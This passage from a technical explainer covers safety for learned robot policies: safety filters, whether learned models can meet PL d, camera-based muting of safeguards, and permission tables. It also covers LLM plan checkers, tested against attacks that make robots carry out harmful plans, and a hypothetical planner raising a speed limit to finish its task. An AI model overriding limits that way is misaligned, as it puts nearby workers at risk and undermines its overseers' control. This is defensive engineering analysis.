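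The policy and the filter share an attention head, which weakens this design in the same way as the shared transmitter on the pressure vessel. If the policy mistakes the worker's toolbox for a carton, the head will probably mark the toolbox as the target, and the filter will stop protecting it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their filter depends on the quality of the VLA. They also found that weak early focus on the right object could serve as a warning. In a test on 80 long tasks, the head's early focus on that object was higher in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time.

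Limits can cover more than position. For example, a warehouse might want the arm to avoid glass bottles but push empty cartons aside. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that accepts such limits in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network estimates the Hamilton-Jacobi value of each command under the stated limit. If the value is too low, the filter samples alternative commands and, from those the network rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original.

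The filter reduced collisions but made the robot much worse at its tasks. In a grasping task, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 76% to 46%, and task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. When the arm headed straight for a forbidden object in the grasping task, it hit familiar objects in 26% of episodes and unfamiliar ones in 52%. The filter did respond to the wording of the instruction, since in 74% of episodes the arm touched an object that the instruction hadn't forbidden. Each of the main figures comes from only 50 scenes, and the researchers say that the filter doesn't guarantee compliance.

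Training such a filter requires a way to detect violations. A formula is enough for distances, but there is no formula for a rule like "don't spill anything". Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as violation detectors on 250 pictures with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations, and two models classified every picture as safe.

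### What happens after a correction

Most of these filters leave the policy unchanged, and Hu and colleagues noticed a problem this causes with AEGIS. The filter would lift the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training examples, and from there the policy sometimes moved erratically and never got back to the task.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on a physical Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Without a filter, the learned policy π0.5 hit the obstacle every time, although it still completed the task in 6 of 20 runs. With an AEGIS-type filter, the arm never hit the obstacle, but it completed the task in only 1 of 20 runs.

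Their remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the demonstrations. People showed the robot several ways to do each task, either along curved and sideways paths on an unobstructed table or around an actual obstacle. Every version of the policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, so the improvement can't come from a larger number of examples. These are the runs that π0.5 completed without a collision:

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Closing a drawer |
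|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Direct path only | Yes | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The varied demonstrations taught the policy to carry on after a detour, but they can't replace the filter, which kept the arm away from the obstacle. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off in the sponge task, the two improved policies avoided familiar obstacles in 80% and 65% of runs, and unfamiliar ones in only 50% and 35%.

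The filter can also slow the arm while keeping it on its planned path, so that the policy stays in familiar positions. Huang and colleagues note that this can't get the arm around an object that blocks the way. In the warehouse, though, waiting on the path may be enough when a worker walks through and leaves.

### What the guarantee depends on

Papers on safety filters often promise theoretical guarantees, which hold under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the system has identified and measured the obstacle correctly and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. In their own simulation, the robot still had a collision in 31% of episodes with AEGIS. They attribute most of these collisions to perception errors and some to parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

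Agarwal measured the effect of position errors by moving the obstacle while his filter still used its starting position. After a shift of 25 millimetres, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, but after 50 millimetres it kept only 28%. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 50 millimetres in about 0.03 seconds. Identifying the wrong object is worse than a small shift. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded against the wrong object.

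The filter's model of the robot also has to match the real robot. In the VLPSA results, leaving the held object out of the model raised the collision rate from 8.8% to 23.3%, because the filter treated the space the object occupied as empty. This may be the most important simulation result for the warehouse, where the arm spends half its time holding boxes of different sizes.

The motors then have to follow the filtered command. In the one-dimensional example, an arm that starts slowing from 1 metre per second has to brake at α times its speed, which is 2 metres per second squared, exactly the Doosan arm's limit. Both Hu and colleagues and Agarwal set α to 10. At that setting, the same arm would stay at full speed until the margin was only 0.1 metres, then have to brake five times as hard as it can. A designer who raises α to make the arm more productive can therefore break the guarantee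 without changing anything else in the software.

Finally, the filter needs at least one allowed command to choose from. If the worker walks towards the arm faster than it can retreat, or if the arm is caught between her and a post, no command satisfies the condition. KNOWS then stops the arm. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command and records the event, so it gives no protection when the situation is worst. His paper acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result rather than a guarantee. Park and colleagues similarly call their condition a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

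### From a graphics card to a safety function

These filters can still be useful, but they have not been shown to be as reliable as the functions that stop conventional robots. Most of those functions must meet PL d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. VLPSA, the best of the filters on SafeLIBERO, had a collision in about one episode in eleven. Huang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, which is encouraging, but even at a minute per run that is only four hours of operation. The obstacles were also objects on a table rather than people.

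A lower collision rate would not be enough either. Wilkinson and colleagues report average computing times, but the separation distance for a certified function depends on a guaranteed maximum response time. Agarwal's filter runs on the same laptop processor as the policy, so if the computer froze, both would stop, whereas a typical PL d function has a second channel. A PL d rating would also require a failure rate for the whole chain, and nobody has established how often the steps from depth camera to occupancy map would miss a person.

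The barrier condition itself adds little difficulty to certification. The rule *v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.2) takes one subtraction and one multiplication, and a safety PLC could enforce it using distances from a safety-rated scanner. This would be similar to the speed and separation monitoring that robot cells already use. Certification becomes much harder when the filter has to recognise objects, map a cluttered table and protect every part of the arm, although these capabilities are also what make such filters attractive.

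The warehouse can still use a research filter if it keeps the scanner and safety controller underneath, with settings that neither the policy nor the filter can change. The arm would then slow down or steer away in many situations where the certified stop would otherwise cut its power. In a risk calculation, the collision rates so far don't justify crediting the filter with more risk reduction than process plants may claim for their ordinary controls, which is a factor of less than ten.

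## Can a learned model itself carry out a safety function?

The safety controller in the warehouse mutes the scanner for ten seconds whenever a full pallet rolls out, because the pallet would otherwise stop the arm. During those ten seconds, nothing protects a worker who walks in beside the pallet. The scanner, like a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), detects that something is there but not what it is. A camera with a learned model could tell the pallet from the worker, so it could let the pallet through and still stop the arm for the worker. It also wouldn't stop the arm for a loose sheet of packaging.

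This is why some robot makers want to put a learned model inside the safety function, where the arm doesn't stop if the model misses a person. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an article Michael Bearman contributed to EHS Today, takes the opposite view. A rough calculation gives that view considerable support.

### One missed person every 100 hours

Suppose people step onto the strip of floor 10 times an hour and the model misses one entry in 1,000:

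$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.01 \text{ missed entries per hour}$$

The model misses one entry every 100 hours. Performance level d (PL d), the usual requirement for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the model's rate is 10,000 times too high. To meet that limit, it could miss only one entry in 10 million.

Engineers disagree about whether a missed detection should count as a failure of the safety function. The hourly failure rates for performance levels mainly describe equipment that breaks, but a model can fail to detect a worker in a grey raincoat while the camera, processor and program are all working as built.

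Standards for conventional sensors deal separately with the limits of what a sensor can detect and the chance that its electronics fail. The maker of a light curtain states the smallest object the curtain can detect, and a tester can check this by passing a rod of that thickness through the beams. The performance level covers electronic failure. Road vehicles have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that come from a system's limited performance rather than from a fault.

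A learned model has no equivalent of the rod. Workers crouch, wear hoods and carry boxes in front of their faces, and detecting a worker in one of these cases doesn't show that the model will detect workers in the others. A misread image can keep the arm moving just as a broken wire can. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, therefore returns to failure rates. It recommends testing human detection on a large database of examples, with the size and coverage worked out from the target failure rate.

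The factor of 10,000 exaggerates the gap because a broken sensor stays broken, so one failure can cause many missed entries. If nobody notices for an eight-hour shift, the sensor misses 80 entries. One such failure in a million hours averages 0.00008 missed entries an hour. The model's rate of 0.01 is still 125 times that, which is far too large a gap to ignore.

### Twenty pictures of the same raincoat

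A camera might take 20 pictures a second, which gives the model many chances to spot each person. How much this helps depends on why it misses people. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of entries the model can't recognise the person in any picture, perhaps because of the raincoat. In all other entries it misses her in each picture with probability *q*, independently of the other pictures. The chance that it misses her in all *n* pictures is:

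$$P = c + (1 - c)\,q^n$$

With *c* at one in 1,000 and *q* at one in 10, the result is:

| Pictures of each entry | Entries missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 3 | about 1 in 500 |
| 5 | about 1 in 990 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The first few pictures remove nearly all of the random misses, and taking more has almost no further benefit. Each extra picture also takes time, which increases the distance the worker has to keep.

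A second model has the same weakness if both models learned from the same pictures. TR 5469 suggests having different teams build them, with different training data, labelling rules and hardware, or using different types of sensor. It also recommends testing and simulation to show that redundant networks don't fail from a common cause. But a simulation that doesn't include raincoats can't reveal that both networks miss people wearing them. Pairing the camera with a laser scanner works better because the scanner measures distances and doesn't have to recognise a person.

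### From a stop decision to a stock count

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much they influence a safety function. The examples in the last column apply its levels to the warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera model decides when the arm must stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model warns technicians that the scanner's window is dirty |
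| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the stop logic for the safety PLC |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model helps engineers to sort test recordings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The learned policy, which may trigger the scanner more or less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | A stock-counting model on an isolated computer |

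If the warehouse lets the policy's computer decide when to mute the scanner, the policy moves from level C to level A1, even though the model itself is unchanged. In the report's example scheme, models at levels A to C may learn only during development, so a model that keeps learning in the warehouse fits only level D.

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards leave gaps, but engineers can fill them with other methods, such as more extensive testing. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One product can contain technology from several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

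One of the report's worked examples is a mobile platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away everything in view is. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D view and orders a protective stop if anything is too close. The network is at usage level A1, and the report puts it in Class II. It estimates distances rather than recognising people, so it doesn't have to identify someone in a raincoat as a person, but its estimates can also be wrong.

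Class II doesn't mean the network has passed. The example lists questions its developers would still have to answer, including how many training images are enough, what happens in a building that differs from those images, and how the network's performance relates to the standards for safety sensors. The example suggests what to measure but sets no pass mark.

### Requirements that are still in draft

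TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform developers but not set requirements. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. BSI's proposal for the series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, explains that existing general safety standards don't fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt such AI.

The series has three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, which developers are to use together with the ordinary functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, according to the same page, and Part 3 gives examples. All three cover both learned models inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The British standards body BSI says that AI specialists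 and functional-safety specialists are writing the series together.

The series was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* ended on 11 April 2026, according to its listing. In June, NVIDIA, which says it convenes the work on TS 22440, still described it as "upcoming". Unless the final text has appeared since then, a company that claims compliance with TS 22440 can only mean a draft.

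### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A learned model produces an answer for every picture, including pictures unlike any in its training data (out-of-distribution inputs). TR 5469 warns that models that classify pictures often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Some designs therefore add a monitor that compares each new picture with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too great.

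*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a design for cars. In its framework, FAME, a monitor detects failures of the AI component and moves the system to a safe state. As in the Simplex architecture, engineers can base their safety argument on the monitor without proving the AI component safe.

The monitor would have to be extremely good, though. If it caught 90% of the warehouse model's misses, the arm would still fail to stop for somebody once every 1,000 hours. To reduce that to once every million hours, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of the misses. TR 5469 says that simple limits on acceptable inputs are unlikely to find the gaps in training data when each input contains very many values, as an image does. Developers can train a second model as the monitor, but then they have to show that it is independent enough of the first.

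The model can also miss people in familiar scenes. An image of a worker half hidden by a pallet under the usual lights may not be unusual. A monitor that checks the model's outputs could help, for example by raising an alarm when a tracked person disappears in the middle of an open floor.

False alarms are a problem too. At 20 pictures a second, the monitor checks 72,000 pictures an hour. If it wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the arm stops about seven times an hour for no reason, and the staff will soon look for a way to turn the monitor off.

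### A forklift in a trailer

On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for building robot safety systems. One use is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors can mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. Muting its safeguards would let it work at full speed, and in this design, cameras mounted around the building supply the information needed to decide when that is safe.

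NVIDIA describes four main components:

1. A learned perception program finds and tracks people and vehicles across several cameras. It turns their movements into events, such as a person entering the loading area or the forklift crossing the entrance to the trailer.
2. A monitor checks for conditions that could make the perception program unreliable, including unfamiliar pictures, blocked cameras and lost connections.
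3. An integrator combines events from different cameras, forwards only those that reach a high confidence threshold and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A state machine, which is a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, tells the forklift to stop, change speed, or mute or restore its own safeguards.

When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area appears empty, the state machine mutes the safeguards. It restores them when a worker enters the area. It also restores them if the monitor reports a problem, such as a failed light or steam in front of a camera, and keeps them on until conditions recover. The state machine runs on a separate part of the chip that has its own power, clock and connections and that NVIDIA rates as capable of SIL 3.

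### When the area isn't clear

Isolation protects the state machine from a crash on the main AI computer, but not from incorrect input. If the perception program fails to detect a worker, the state machine correctly follows its rules and leaves the forklift's safeguards off. The SIL 3 rating applies to part of the hardware, but a safety function's rating has to cover the whole chain from camera to brakes.

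The same model would be much less dangerous if it could only add stops:

| What goes wrong | The model can only add stops | The model can mute safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a person | The forklift's own safeguards still protect her | The safeguards stay off |
| The model reports a person who isn't there | The forklift stops for no reason | The safeguards come back on and the forklift slows down |
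| The AI computer crashes | The forklift loses an extra layer of protection | The safeguards stay off until the state machine detects the crash |

Suppose people enter the loading area 10 times an hour, half of them while the safeguards are off, and the perception model misses one entry in 1,000. About once every 200 hours, somebody will be near a forklift whose safeguards are off because the model has classified the area as clear. If the model could only add stops, its misses would never turn the safeguards off.

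Developers need to choose the confidence threshold carefully for the same reason. Ignoring doubtful reports makes sense when they would cause unnecessary stops, but here a doubtful report of a person may be the only reason to end the muting. NVIDIA lets developers customise these rules, so they could require high confidence before muting the safeguards and restore them even on a doubtful report of a person. They would also have to consider anyone already inside the trailer, whom the outside cameras may not see.

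Whether such a system makes a site safer also depends on what it replaces. If workers currently turn off the forklift's safeguards for the whole job, as the operators in West Virginia bypassed their interlocks, the cameras could prevent many injuries even if they occasionally miss someone. The warehouse could similarly use a camera model during the ten seconds when the scanner is already muted, because a model that stops the arm for 999 of 1,000 people is clearly better than no protection. But lengthening the muting because the camera is there would be a mistake.

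TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. The inspection supports the design but doesn't show how often the cameras miss people, and NVIDIA's description doesn't include a detection rate.

### Digit without its fence

Agility Robotics wants to use learned person detection so that its two-legged robot, Digit, can work without a fence around it. The company is designing the fifth generation of Digit to share a space with people while keeping a safe distance from them, an approach it calls cooperative safety. The robot is meant to detect people using an onboard NVIDIA IGX Thor computer. According to NVIDIA, the detection system will also use Halos Core, the operating-system layer of Halos.

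Without the fence, a person who goes undetected could walk up to the robot. In that respect, removing the fence is like muting a safeguard permanently. Even when a person is detected, Digit still has to stop without falling over.

Agility acknowledges that learned detection needs its own kind of evidence. It wants developers to measure how well their models perform, find out why they fail, and keep checking them after deployment in case conditions change or performance declines. These aims are sensible, but the company's account contains no figures for Digit's detection system.

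NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory will check the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body decides on certification. A US accreditation board has accredited the laboratory, but the product it will inspect runs on NVIDIA's hardware. Neither company's announcement cites an independent test of how often the system misses people, so there is no basis yet for comparing the system with PL d.

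Mantis Robotics (2026) reports that the certification company SGS Fimko has certified its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence and can move at up to 10 metres per second, and that all of the arm's safety functions meet PL d. The company advertises the arm as "Physical AI", but it describes the detection as range-based and doesn't say that a learned model performs it. An arm that slows down for any nearby object doesn't have to tell a person from a pallet. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a robot can work safely without a fence, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned model can recognise people reliably enough.

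## Who and what should be allowed to command a robot?

The warehouse's scanner and speed monitor protect people only while their settings are correct, and somebody can always change them. Two programs and four people have some reason to command the arm or alter its software. The programs are the learned policy and a task planner, a language model that decides where each box goes. The people are the worker at the bench, a remote operator who helps when the arm gets stuck, a maintenance technician, and an engineer at the manufacturer.

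Security engineers divide up authority by least privilege, which means that each person or program gets the permissions its task needs and no others. For the box-moving cell, that could look like this:

| | Motions | Where and when | Relaxing a safeguard | Changing software or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Joint and gripper targets, up to fixed speed and force limits | Above the conveyor and pallet, in automatic mode, with the strip of floor empty | No | No |
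| Task planner | Named skills only, such as "pick box 7" | Same as the policy | No | No |
| Worker on site | Start and restart | From a spot with a view of the whole cell | No | No |
| Remote operator | Named skills at reduced speed | With a live picture, working safeguards and nobody in local control | No | No |
| Maintenance technician | Any joint motion below 250 mm/s | Beside the arm, in manual mode, holding the enabling device | One safeguard at a time, with a key and a time limit | Yes, on site, with a key and a written record |
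| Manufacturer | None | Never | No | May offer signed updates but not install them |

The policy chooses its own paths, so it must be able to move the joints freely inside its zone. It doesn't need permission to mute the scanner when a pallet is ready, because a simple sensor can detect the pallet and the safety controller can start the ten seconds of muting itself. The planner only chooses boxes and places, so it is not allowed to command the joints.

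The worker sees the cell better than anyone else, so she may restart the arm after a stop. She may not bypass the safety interlocks, partly because her job is to keep the pallets moving. The operators who bypassed their interlocks in West Virginia were also trying to get production going. The remote operator sees only what the cameras show, so the arm moves slowly when she controls it.

The technician has the widest permissions because some repairs are impossible with every safeguard on. In return, she has to be there in person, and her bypass expires automatically after a set time. The manufacturer's engineer knows the software best but can't tell whether somebody is standing next to a particular arm, so the warehouse decides when to install an update.

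Both programs and everyone except the manufacturer may also stop the arm. An unnecessary stop delays the warehouse by only a few minutes. But a manufacturer that could stop every arm it had sold might halt a thousand warehouses through one mistake or one stolen password.

Robot makers already offer parts of such a table. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Configuring users*, a page from a drive maker's manual, lists separate rights for requesting access, controlling the robot, and moving individual joints. Only an administrator can assign these rights, so anyone with the administrator's password can grant all of them.

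### Enforcing the table

Something has to block each forbidden command, and the motor drives are the lowest level of control that can do it. A torque limit set there holds whatever torque the policy commands. But drives often accept new settings over the same cable as motion commands, in which case the warehouse also has to lock the limit against changes.

A skill interface prevents the planner from issuing raw motor commands. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) built one for a kitchen robot whose planner was the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The model can call skills such as "pick" and "pour", but it cannot specify a joint angle or a path. A call to pour contains a target, a tilt angle and a duration. Software checks that every field is present and of the right type, that the angle and duration are within set bounds, and that the target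 is an object the cameras have found. Conventional planning software then works out a path, and the arm moves only if the path passes a collision test in a 3D model of the scene.

When a request is ambiguous, the model gets even fewer permissions. It can look at the scene and ask the user which cup she means, but it can't call any skill that moves the arm.

Across four pouring tasks with ten trials each, this system succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed script and 47.5% for the same language model without a fixed order of steps. Both language model versions used the same skills and checks, so the difference between them measures the value of the fixed order rather than of the interface. On the hardest task, the system succeeded in six of ten trials and the script in one, so a planner with narrow permissions can still be much more flexible than a fixed program.

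Hong and colleagues also ran ten trials in which the robot put fruit into a bowl. The one failure was a collision. The system had incorrectly estimated a position near the edge of the camera's view, and the collision check used the same wrong estimate.

The safety controller should handle zones and operating modes. When a technician selects manual mode with a key, single point of control prevents the planner, the policy and the remote operator from commanding the robot until she hands control back.

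Once she has tested the cell, she locks the safety settings, and the controller computes a checksum, a short number derived from all of them. If somebody moves the edge of the scanner's zone by a centimetre, the checksum will almost certainly change, and anyone can compare the checksum on the display with the one in the test record. This works well for catching accidental changes, but somebody who deliberately rewrites the settings may be able to compute a matching checksum. Protection against tampering therefore needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

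### Signed permissions in ROS 2

Programs on a robot also command one another. In ROS, they exchange messages over named channels called topics. The original version had no access control for topics, according to *SROS* (2016), an early project to secure the framework, so any program could write to any of them.

ROS 2 can restrict the messages with two signed files. The first covers the whole system and, according to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, sets rules such as how to treat a program that can't prove its identity. The second belongs to one named program and can limit which topics that program reads and writes. In the example in ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, this file ends with the default "DENY", which forbids every topic not listed. In the warehouse, the policy's file would let the policy read camera images and joint positions and write joint targets. If the policy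 tried to write to a topic that changes the speed limit, the system would block the message.

Anybody who edits the file must sign it again with a private key, and the other programs check the signature with a matching certificate. Whoever holds the key can therefore grant any permission in the file. The tutorial keeps the key in the same folder tree as the signed files, which is convenient for learning but wrong for the warehouse. If the policy's computer held the key, a program on it could rewrite its own permissions.

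These protections have gaps that a buyer could easily overlook:

- ROS 2 leaves security off by default. Even with security on, a program with faulty files still starts, without protection, unless the engineer has also chosen a setting called "Enforce".
- Several programs can share one set of permissions. If the policy shares a set with a maintenance tool, it gets everything the tool may do.
- The files control which topics a program uses but not the values it sends. A target that would swing the arm at 2 metres per second passes as easily as a slow one.
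- Ubuntu's *Robotics security*, a guide from the makers of the Ubuntu operating system, explains that this access control covers messages between programs. It doesn't limit what a program does on its own computer.

Because of the last two gaps, the permission files can't replace the limits in the drives and the safety controller.

### Updates

Manufacturers can sign updates in the same way. The signature shows who made the update and that nobody has altered it since. A correctly signed file can still contain a badly trained policy, so the warehouse has to repeat its tests and should keep the old version in case the new one fails them.

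The safety controller's software needs a different signing key from the policy's, and preferably a technician should install it on site. Otherwise a single faulty or forged update could both replace the policy and loosen the limits on it overnight, in every warehouse that uses the arm.

### Testing a plan against written rules

A skill interface would accept "put the solvent drum beside the heater" as long as the cameras had found a drum and a heater. To block it, somebody has to write a rule, and the rule has to be in a form that software can test. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic:

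$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{holding(drum)} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{at(heater)}\big)$$

**G** means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". At every step, if the arm is holding the drum, it must not be at the heater. The plan "pick drum", "move to heater", "place drum" breaks this rule at its second step, so the checker rejects it before the arm moves.

A plan can also be impossible to carry out, for instance because it places a box before picking it up. *SLoSa* (2026), a project on small planning models, treats this as a separate kind of error. Its checker first checks whether the plan can run from start to finish and only then tests the safety rules. Otherwise, a planner could earn a good safety score with plans that never work.

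*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied temporal logic to robots run by language models, and noted that other researchers had already used a variant of this logic for safety in programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Somebody still had to write the formulas, and a rule about one warehouse's heater is no use in another building.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks the plans a language model makes for a robot. A second language model receives general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a map of the robot's surroundings, and turns the rules into formulas about the places and people on the map. It never receives the user's request, so a user has little chance of getting it to drop a rule. Ordinary software then compares each plan with the formulas and overrides any that breaks one.

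The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against users who were trying to make a wheeled robot do harm, with 210 simulated runs for each type of attack. Under the most effective type, the unprotected robot carried out 92.3% of the harmful plans. With RoboGuard, it carried out 2.3% and still did every safe task. When attackers could see RoboGuard's internal workings, the robot carried out 5.2% of the harmful plans. The 92.3% figure doesn't reflect normal use, because the unprotected robot complied only 1.3% of the time when users simply asked for something harmful.

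Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. The failures came from the formulas. Some of the tests depended, for example, on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. If the language model misses that, the formula will be incomplete, and the software will correctly enforce it as written.

### The same checker in somebody else's test

RoboGuard did much worse when another group chose the dangers it was tested on. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the group's own system, SafeGate; with SELP, a checker that takes its rules from the wording of the command; and with two language models that judged each command directly. SafeGate has a language model list the possible hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person being served. Fixed rules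 then authorise the command, reject it or send it to a human.

| | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands held up (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

Many of the dangers came from missing information. One command was to bring a bottle from the fridge to somebody in the bedroom, without any indication of its contents. No rule forbids carrying a bottle, so a checker that only looks for broken rules approves the command. In another simulation with 30 hazardous tasks, RoboGuard authorised 28.

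SafeGate's result needs some caution, partly because Obi and colleagues developed both its hazard library and the test. No failures in 100 commands is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. And SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. These figures cover only the decision to accept a command. SafeGate also checks the finished plan and monitors the robot as it works, but the paper describes real-robot trials of those parts only in general terms.

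All of these checkers depend on the information they are given about the world. RoboGuard imposed no rule about a person until the robot had found that person and added her to its map. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls such checks essential but points out that they "remain plan-level claims". In the warehouse, the plan "carry box 7 to the pallet" could satisfy every rule while the policy that executes it swings the arm's elbow into a post.

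### Approval and control from a distance

The warehouse could instead have a person approve each plan, but that permission is only as reliable as the person's attention. In Obi's test, GPT-4o referred 48% of the safe commands to a human, and SafeGate referred 5%. If those rates held for an arm that moves 300 boxes an hour, GPT-4o would refer a harmless plan about 145 times an hour, or once every 25 seconds, and SafeGate about 14 times an hour. Someone who answers every 25 seconds, and almost always says yes, will probably stop reading the plans.

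Remote operation adds delay. Assume that the picture reaches the remote operator 0.2 seconds late, that she needs 0.9 seconds to notice a person and press stop, and that the command and the controller take another 0.2 seconds. The reaction time is then 1.3 seconds. With the arm from the earlier separation example, which moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake, the required distance becomes:

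$$S = 1.6 \times (1.3 + 0.3) + 1.0 \times 1.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 4.21 \text{ m}$$

Because the worker's bench is 1.5 metres away, even an alert remote operator cannot replace the scanner, although she can still do useful work such as choosing which of two tangled boxes the arm should lift first.

The connection between a robot and its operator can also fail. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second starts braking 0.2 seconds after the last signal, and slows at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 45 centimetres before it stops. On a poor wireless network, a limit of 0.2 seconds without a signal might stop the arm repeatedly. Raising the limit to 2 seconds prevents those stops, but the arm can then travel 2.25 metres with nobody in control.

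The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets similar limits for mobile machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. The remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. A machine driven by remote control must stop automatically if a validation signal does not arrive within a set time, though the Regulation gives no figure for it.

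Autonomous machines must also carry out their safety functions themselves, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. These rules don't cover a robot arm bolted to the floor. The permission table gives the warehouse's remote operator more authority than a supervisor would get, since she can call skills. That is defensible only because the scanner and speed monitor stay on no matter what she commands.

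### Keeping the stop circuit out of reach

The policy's computer should be able to request a stop but not to cancel, delay or redefine one. This requires a stop circuit with its own processor and wiring, which sends its status to the policy's computer and accepts only stop requests from it. The computer, like a camera model that can only add stops, can then halt the arm unnecessarily but can't disable anyone's protection.

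Write access can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm. A planner that can write code might raise a speed limit because the limit keeps the task from finishing, or a technician might copy the wrong settings file to the wrong address.

SafeGate's software monitor rejects all further actions once it has halted the robot, so the planner can't override the stop. But if the monitor runs on the planner's computer, a program with enough rights there could alter the monitor. ROS 2's permission files wouldn't prevent that, because they control only messages.

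In the 2017 Triton attack, outsiders also reached an industrial plant's safety controller, even though it was separate hardware. Some safety controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program unless the key is left in the programming position.

Robots have the same weakness, and usually fewer layers of protection. Since 2025, researchers have disclosed flaws in commercial robots that let outsiders take command of them. An outsider who can command only the policy is still limited by the scanner and the speed monitor, but one who can also change the safety settings has every permission in the table, regardless of what the warehouse wrote in it.

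Robot cybersecurity has received less research than the danger warrants. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity. The two cannot be separated in a robot whose physical safety depends on its settings.

### The cost of tight permissions

Narrow permissions make a robot less useful. The kitchen robot can't stir until somebody adds a stirring skill and a matching motion template. Narrow permissions also take work to write. *SROS* calls writing a complete set of ROS permissions by hand "a daunting task", and *SROS2* (2022) describes tools that draft the permissions from whatever the running system is doing. The draft saves time, but someone has to check it carefully, because if the policy was already writing to a topic it shouldn't use, the draft will allow it.

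People also disable safeguards that stop them too often. Gemini 2.5 Flash held up 73 of 83 safe commands in Obi's test, and a warehouse with such a checker would probably switch it off within a week. Uber's engineers had disabled emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A somewhat looser rule may protect people better than a strict one if they are less likely to bypass it.

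Broad permissions leave safety to the model's judgement, and the evidence that this judgement is reliable is poor. Without added safeguards, the lowest rate of harmful runs that Zhu and colleagues found was about one in eleven.

The warehouse can be stricter in some columns of the table than in others. It can allow motions fairly freely, because the drives and the safety controller still limit a bad one. If the log shows repeated requests from the planner for a harmless skill it doesn't have, an engineer can add that skill after testing it. Permission to relax a safeguard or change its settings should remain tightly restricted even when that is inconvenient, because there may be no other layer left to catch a mistake.

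## What should a robot do when cutting the power is dangerous?

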